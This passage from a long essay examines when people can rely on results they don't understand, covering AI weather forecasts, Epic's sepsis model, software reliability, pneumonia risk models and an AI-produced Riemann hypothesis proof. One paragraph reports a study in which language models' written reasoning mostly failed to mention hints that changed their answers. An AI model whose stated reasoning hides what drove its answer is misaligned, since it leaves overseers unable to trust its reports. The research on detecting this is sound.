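where V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, g is the strength of gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure, which balances the outward effects of the circular motion and the Earth's spin. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from both the full-data networks and those without strong cyclones broke this rule. The full-data networks predicted strong cyclones well anyway, much as Vafa's transformer predicted orbits without using Newton's law. Sun and colleagues concluded that the missing examples mattered more than the missing law.

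The researchers tested only one kind of network and one kind of extreme weather, although they expect similar limits in other models that learn the same way. Some of them argue in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, about Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, that models can predict weather new to one region by learning from similar events elsewhere. This agrees with the result across oceans.

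Newer models have done well on real cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues compared several with ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, a Google DeepMind model called FGN gave a higher probability than ECMWF's forecasts to the places where the storm went. FGN underestimated the strongest winds, possibly because the historical data on which it mostly trained also underestimate them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a model also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, and built by the paper's own authors, predicted strength better than a leading specialised physics-based model. The US National Hurricane Center has received that model's live forecasts since June 2025.

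These results don't contradict Sun's experiment, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a Chinese model, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on the few storms that turned sharply. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models were also better at forecasting record-breaking extremes. The good average performance of learned models therefore supports relying on them for most weather and most cyclone tracks more than for sharply turning storms or record-breaking extremes.

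### A formula for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a formula that scores each patient's risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis formula on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, across 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect formula gives 1. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold that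 Epic recommended, the formula missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for discrimination across outside tests.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and these results. One is that the formula used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the formula could gain accuracy from those suspicions. This resembles leakage in a held-out test, and it makes a formula look most accurate in cases doctors have already recognized, where it is least useful.

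Epic's original formula was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a constant, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Epic kept the formula proprietary, but a formula of this kind is far easier to read than AIFS, so complexity wasn't the problem. The second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees and is harder to read, but it works better, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

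Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, just after each system began using it. They ran the original version in the background on the same patients. The second version's discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it was better at every site. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were about right.

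Most alerts would still be false. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the formula caught 60% of the sepsis cases. At Michigan, 4.1% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis, and the formula raised a false alert in about 17% of the others. Out of 10,000 visits, it would catch about 246 of 410 sepsis cases and raise about 1,630 false alerts, so only 13% of its alerts would be correct. The highest share of correct alerts at any site was 26%.

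The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the formula detected about 42% of all Michigan cases. The threshold that detected 60% was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't assume that another hospital's threshold will work for it.

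Using the formula can also change the record by which people judge it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Under the definition in this study, a patient has sepsis only if doctors have taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs have deteriorated. An alert might prompt doctors to take the culture and give the antibiotics, making the patient more likely to count as a case. Or the treatment might prevent the deterioration, so that a useful alert counts as a false one. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new formula came in, which suggests that neither effect was large, but the two could have partly cancelled out.

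Even an accurate alert may not help patients, but a randomised trial can show whether it does. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of an AI system that helps radiologists read breast scans. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists using the system found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Some of the extra cancers they found might never have caused harm. A follow-up in 2026 found that cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers. The researchers did not need to explain how the network worked to get these results, though radiologists still made the decisions.

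### How long a record would have to be

A good record is much weaker evidence when a single failure would be a disaster. Critical computer systems in passenger aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

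By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours on average takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 82 years for 10,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did similar calculations for testing before use and noted that engineers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

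Adding up operating hours from many copies of the same software assumes that every copy faces the same chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to use its reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another. For example, millions of flights in ordinary weather are poor evidence of how flight software will perform in volcanic ash.

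They also calculate what someone should expect if a system's record is all she has to go on. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and she had no idea of its failure rate beforehand, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10 without one is about 99%, but the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. For an even chance of a billion more hours, a tester would need to have seen a billion already. Someone who expects that much after a short test must have had strong reasons beforehand, such as a simple design or a well-understood theory. People usually lack such reasons for a large neural network.

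Taking a majority vote among several different systems helps less than it seems to, because the systems, like proof checkers, may share faults. In experiments, programs that separate teams wrote for the same task failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. In Sun's experiment, all five networks trained on data without strong cyclones made the same kind of mistake, so a vote among them would not have corrected it.

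Retraining AIFS changed its constants, so the second version is strictly a new formula. The first version's record is evidence only that similar methods have worked before. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if nothing was known about a method beforehand and it has succeeded all n times, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. That would be encouraging for a weather forecast but is far too low for a flight control system.

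Faster testing can help in some cases. Butler and Finelli consider a system that receives one input a day but that a computer can test in a tenth of a second per input. Engineers could then test for a failure rate of one in a billion per ten hours in about 1.3 years, instead of more than a million years. Each test still needs a right answer to compare with the output. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also reject a single fixed limit on what people can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

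### When a record justifies trust

People learn from a record only if they find out about the mistakes. Forecasters and the public learn within days whether it rained. Hospitals used Epic's first formula for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and each saw only its own patients. Complaints can be especially misleading. The night worker whom the payroll network overpays, for instance, may not report it, so an office that relied on complaints could conclude that the formula never fails.

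The number of successful uses needed to justify trusting a formula depends on what a failure would cost. If a formula has worked 10,000 times without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.03%. The expected loss per use is then at most about 3p if a failure would cost £100, but could be as high as £30,000 if a failure would cost £100 million.

Conditions also have to stay much the same, or people have to notice any change. The soil data fed to AIFS changed within months of its launch, and the sepsis formula's patients differed from hospital to hospital. Someone who knows where the inputs come from can often see such a change coming and test for it, as ECMWF did before its 2026 upgrade. Such testing is still necessary when a formula has a long record under the old conditions.

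A fallback limits the harm from a mistake, but only if people know when to use it. The networks trained without strong cyclones gave no warning that their forecasts were wrong. A second system of a different kind can provide that warning, because if AIFS and the IFS predict very different storms, at least one must be wrong. But the two are not fully independent. ECMWF notes that AIFS still depends on the physics-based system for training data and starting conditions, so an error there could affect both forecasts. If ECMWF switched off the IFS because AIFS had better scores, it would lose both its fallback and the starting point for every AIFS forecast.

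## Whether relying on a result requires understanding it

The engineers who train AIFS can't say why its constants give good forecasts, but they know a lot about weather and how to score a forecast. Whether people must understand a result before relying on it depends on what they would need to understand, and on whether every user must understand it or whether it is enough that someone does.

### What has to be understood, and by whom

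People can understand a formula, the thing it describes, or the procedure used to check it, and they can understand any one of these without the others. A payroll clerk might know that the network computes |x1 − x2| but not that some shifts cross midnight. A forecaster may know why rain makes soil wet without knowing what AIFS does with soil moisture. A statistician who knows nothing about weather or networks can still check that nobody used the test cases in training.

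In mathematics, the counterparts are the proof, the statement and the proof checker. The experts who certified the Riemann hypothesis understood the statement and the checker, but nobody understood the proof. They needed to understand the statement. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians take it for granted that the natural numbers here start at 1. An AI system that starts them at 0 can formally prove that the theorem is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

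The person who relies on a result doesn't have to be the one who understands it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work alone. He concluded that either a person can know something by relying on others who have the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows it. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes a similar observation about mathematics, where a paper may have 20 authors who each understand only their own part.

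These cases don't show that people can rely on a result no one understands. Somebody vouched for each part of the physics paper because they understood that part. No engineer can vouch for a particular unit of AIFS in this way, but engineers can vouch for the tests, and people who trust the forecasts depend on those engineers much as Hardwig's physicists depended on each other.

### The case that reliability is enough

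Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing a computer simulation's result without following the calculation. The simulation only has to be reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable method to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, which can't be assumed after a lucky cup from a bad machine.

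In Goldman's theory, a method only has to be reliable, and nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek want scientists to give reasons for believing it is reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons. Scientists can check that the program correctly solves its equations and that its results match measurements. They can also see whether models with different structures agree, look at the history of successes and failures, and ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion a weak source on its own.

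These sources must also be reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. Its results can be trusted only if the random number generator is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

Their account suits learned formulas fairly well, although a trained network usually has no equations to check it against except its own, so trust in it has to depend more on comparison with measurements. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if, like the networks in Sun's cyclone experiment, they have the same structure and differ only in their training data or random starting points.

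Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both drugs because they could see that patients improved. London also warns that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so asking for an explanation can distract from asking whether a treatment works.

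Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave survivors drugs to suppress them. The drugs did so, but in a trial whose results appeared in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Doctors had given a harmful treatment because the explanation for it was convincing, and they learned of the harm only when a trial compared death rates.

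The main difficulty for reliabilism, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that a method's reliability depends on which set of cases is counted, and somebody has to choose the set. The payroll formula is right for 99% of all the firm's shifts, 100% of day shifts and no night shifts. All three figures are correct, but a clerk holding one pay slip needs to know which one to use. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because a group containing only this pay slip has no track record. To choose a suitable group, the clerk has to know that the formula's accuracy depends on whether the shift crosses midnight and not on the worker's surname.

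Aspirin raises the same problem. Its long record in adults was weak evidence that it was safe for children with flu or chickenpox, and in the early 1980s researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in such children. John Vane's 1971 explanation of how aspirin relieves pain hadn't revealed this danger. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had taken the drug with children who hadn't. So a record can also show which groups to treat separately, but sometimes only after people in those groups have been harmed.

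### Evidence that connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model's opacity matters less than the evidence connecting it to the phenomenon it models. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". She asks whether scientists can use an opaque model to understand a phenomenon, which is more demanding than using it to predict, but her answer is also relevant to trust.

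She compares two image classifiers. One tells skin cancers from harmless marks. Doctors already know that a mark's appearance is connected with cancer, because they use it in diagnosis and can confirm the results with biopsies. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Its makers suggested that hormones before birth affect the shape of the face, but the network might have been responding to grooming or the angle of the camera. Both networks are opaque, but there is far more independent evidence connecting a mark's appearance with cancer than connecting facial appearance with sexual orientation.

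Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that scientists must understand a model to some extent to explain a phenomenon with it. This seems right about explanation. If nobody knows which features of a mole the skin network responds to, its output doesn't explain why a particular mole is dangerous.

For prediction, Sullivan's condition is more plausible, but the evidence has to concern the connection the model uses. Soil moisture and rain are connected, but AIFS had learned to use the connection in an unphysical way. Engineers needed to know how its rain forecasts responded to soil moisture, and they could learn this by changing an input and watching the output. That requires much less than understanding what all the constants do.

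### The patients with asthma

One of the best-known arguments for understanding a formula comes from an American project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that another system trained on the same data produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

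The rule was true of the data because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The researchers decided not to use the network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. A formula that puts their risk at 5% will do well on a held-out test drawn from the hospital's records. If the hospital then sends them home because their predicted risk is low, four times as many will die. The formula correctly predicts what happens to these patients with intensive care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen to them without that care.

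People who read the rule found the problem before anyone was harmed, but only because they knew that asthma is dangerous and could find out how hospitals treated these patients. Someone who knew no medicine might have found the rule as acceptable as any other.

Caruana and colleagues recommended a model that adds up the values from a separate curve for each patient characteristic, plus terms for some pairs of characteristics. Doctors can inspect and change each curve. On 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model was about as accurate as less readable methods. It learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, but doctors could see this mistake and correct that part of the model. Deleting asthma from the data would be less effective, because other entries, such as wheezing, could stand in for it.

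Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions, instead of using opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. A simple explanation that matches an opaque formula's output in 90% of cases misdescribes the formula in the other 10%. If it matched in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the formula.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age and number of arrests. American courts have used COMPAS, a secret commercial formula, to estimate whether defendants will offend again. On data from Florida, a much simpler rule was about as accurate. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Rudin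 suggests that such rules often exist because when many different formulas fit the data about equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues found for networks, some of them are likely to be simple.

This is a strong argument against using an opaque formula without first looking for a readable one. It is weaker for images and weather, where the inputs are millions of numbers that mean little individually. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but people still can't tell how the network decides that two parts are similar. Nobody has a short equation that forecasts the weather as well as AIFS.

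Readable formulas can also fail. Epic's first sepsis formula was of a simple kind, and its main problems were that outsiders couldn't see it and that it had had too little independent testing. London would limit each system to tasks on which tests have shown it works. Nobody had tested the pneumonia models on deciding whom to send home, so his rule would also have kept them out of use. But someone has to notice that predicting deaths and choosing treatments are different tasks, which takes some understanding of how the hospital works.

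### Whether seeing the workings helps people catch mistakes

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether readable models help people catch mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a formula. Some could see its constants, while others saw only its output. Each version displayed either two inputs or eight, but all gave the same predictions.

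People who saw a formula with two inputs and its constants were better at predicting its output. They weren't significantly more inclined to follow its good advice, though, and people who could see the constants were worse at correcting large mistakes, such as when the formula overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from noticing how odd the apartment was.

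Doctors can have similar trouble. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing predictions from an AI that was deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia too often in very old patients, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over seeing the predictions alone.

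In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding explanations to a language model's answers made people rely on them more, whether or not the answers were correct. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contradicted themselves or when the model gave sources. This suggests that explanations help most when they give people something to check.

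A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions for language models and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in only 39%. Later models may disclose more, but a person can't tell from the text alone whether it leaves out a reason that affected the answer.

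None of these studies had specialists spend weeks examining a formula before anyone used it, which the pneumonia researchers could do. The studies are good evidence against relying on busy users to catch mistakes case by case, but they provide less evidence about how well careful inspection by specialists works.

### A readable formula that nobody can explain

Symbolic regression can produce an equation that fits on one line, but people may not know why it works. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues found such an equation in simulations of dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. They wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the masses and positions of halos within about 100 million light years.

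They trained a network on the simulations and then searched for short equations that reproduced what its parts computed. The best result was

excess density = C1 + S/(C2 + C3·M),

where M is the mass of the halo and S is a sum over its neighbours. Each neighbour of mass m at distance r adds

(C4 + m)/(C5 + (C6·r)^C7)

to the sum. The seven constants came from fitting the data. The equation had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that the researchers had designed by hand.

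With suitable constants, heavy neighbours add more to the formula's sum than light ones, and distant neighbours add less, much as one would expect from gravity. But nobody had derived the formula from the theory of gravity or explained the values of its constants. Balmer's formula was similarly unexplained before Bohr. The expression alone doesn't show whether it would still work in a universe with a different amount of dark matter.

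The equation did lose less accuracy than the network on halos unlike those used in training. The researchers repeated the training without the halos in the densest surroundings, about a fifth of the data, and tested both on those halos. The network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the equation's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. So a simple form may help a formula stay accurate on new cases even if nobody can explain it, although this was a single test on simulated data.

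### Mathematicians' disagreement about unread proofs

Many mathematicians disliked how Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released, even if they thought it was right. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In The Indian Express, the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan asks whether a theorem that someone proves but nobody can understand would "even count as proven."

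In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof and share its ideas. A proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle go through the proof themselves. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians take many results from other fields on trust. But someone who understands an argument can find its mistakes, discuss them and use its ideas elsewhere.

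One might object that people can also run Lean themselves instead of taking Alpöge's or Claude's word. This gives them good evidence that the theorem is true, but they don't learn why it is true. The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof than as a reason to doubt the theorem. This also fits Duede and Davey's view that a transparent checker can give people knowledge of a theorem even if they can't read the proof.

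William Thurston distinguished believing a result from understanding it in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He thought mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not by how many theorems they prove. In his view, Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial mainly because people who believed the theorem still wanted to understand why it was true. He compared them to someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises they didn't want a list of answers.

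Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, explains why this matters more now. To solve a hard problem, people used to have to develop new methods, teach them to students and connect them with other work, so mathematicians could treat solved problems as a sign of general progress. An AI system can solve the problem without any of this. Tao says a solution must still be checked, explained clearly, absorbed by other mathematicians and finally given a place in the standard theory.

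According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the 17 million lines contain such a connection, mathematicians still have to find it.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He doesn't think polished writing by an AI system will be enough. When human authors struggle with a step, they often leave signs, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that tell readers where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy lacks these signs.

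Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, takes a more favourable view of such proofs. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes interviews, recorded before Alpöge's announcement, about how mathematicians would react to a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human could understand. De Moura said it would be a major result even if nobody understood it at first, provided people had checked the statement and several different kernels had accepted the proof. Researchers could then study it one part at a time. Ken Ono, of the University of Virginia, pointed out that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the hypothesis. Jordan Ellenberg, of the University of Wisconsin, said an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read wouldn't be a proof for him.

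People can use the theorem at once in some cases. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether a large number n is prime, which repeats a short calculation with different starting numbers. A prime passes every time. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that if the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true, any odd composite number fails for at least one starting number no larger than 2(ln n)². For a number of about 100 digits, this limit is roughly 106,000. Before November 2026, a number that passed all these tests was certainly prime only if the hypothesis was true. The certified theorem removes that condition, and nobody needs to understand its proof to run the test. (People already had other ways to identify primes, so the practical benefit is small.)

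People who rely on a result do need to understand its statement. For a prime p, the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats after at most p − 1 digits, and 1/7 reaches this maximum by repeating every six digits. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes reach the maximum if a generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. But his proof requires the hypothesis for functions outside the families in Alpöge's library, so the result is still conditional. Someone who knew only that "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" had been proved could easily assume that Hooley's result no longer depended on an unproved hypothesis.

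De Moura and Tao may disagree less than it seems. Tao's rule is about what mathematicians should publish and value, and Miller's test works whether or not they follow it. In the same interviews, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished proofs that people can't understand because nobody has explained them well from proofs too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. Mathematicians could work on the first kind, with help from AI systems, but a proof of the second kind would do little more than increase their confidence in something they already believed.

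Alpöge's proof seems to belong mostly to the first kind. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its real length as 60,000 pages, and the later version by Sernau and colleagues is far shorter. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, has also released a draft that takes a different approach, written without AI and under 1,000 pages long. Masullo says it isn't ready for submission, but Off the Kuff reports that Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, finds it credible.

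### What someone who understands a result can do

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that understanding consists of abilities. People who understand a proof can do more than confirm each step. They can see how someone might have found it, and they can find others like it. His example begins with an observation by Diophantus. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2², and so is their product, 65, which is 8² + 1². This always happens, because

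(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone can verify the formula by multiplying out both sides, but the calculation doesn't show where the formula came from. Avigad's second proof uses the numbers a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since a + bi times c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, taking norms gives the formula.

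Both proofs justify the same belief equally well, but someone who knows the second can extend it. If she replaces i with a square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same argument gives

(a² + 2b²)(c² + 2d²) = (ac − 2bd)² + 2(ad + bc)².

For example, 3 is 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 is 3² + 2 × 1², so she knows that their product, 33, must also have this form. It is 1² + 2 × 4².

She can also foresee where the pattern might fail. The argument needs a number system whose norm is the right sum of squares, and mathematicians have proved that no suitable system exists for three squares. She should therefore doubt that a product of two sums of three squares is always another one. It isn't, since 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², but their product, 15, is not a sum of three squares.

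Understanding also helps people repair mistakes. Klowden and Tao point out that one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the proof has a clear strategy and resembles earlier successful arguments, mathematicians can often fix the error without abandoning the approach. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI system. According to The Indian Express, it withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Someone who understood the construction's purpose could better judge whether another could replace it.

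*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways of reproducing an AI system's mathematical result. People can rebuild the formal proof, run the system again or independently reconstruct the argument. Rebuilding the proof, as dozens of people did with Alpöge's library, confirms the result even if no one knows how it works. But only someone who can reconstruct the argument is likely to know whether it could be adapted to the functions Hooley needed.

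The same abilities are useful outside mathematics. Once scientists knew that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme, they could explain why a small daily dose is enough to reduce clotting. Platelets, the blood cells that start clots, can't make more of the enzyme, so the effect lasts for the rest of their lives. Doctors couldn't have learned this from the older evidence that aspirin relieved headaches, although that evidence was still as good as before.

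These abilities needn't belong to a person. Avigad deliberately describes them in a way that could apply to a student, a community of mathematicians or a neural network. If Claude can shorten its proof, repair it and extend it to new functions, it has some of the abilities that make up understanding on Avigad's account, even if no human does. People would then have to decide when to rely on those abilities. Lean can check an extended proof, but if a hospital asks an AI system which patients its sepsis formula will fail on, no proof checker can confirm the answer. The hospital will have to test it on patients' records.
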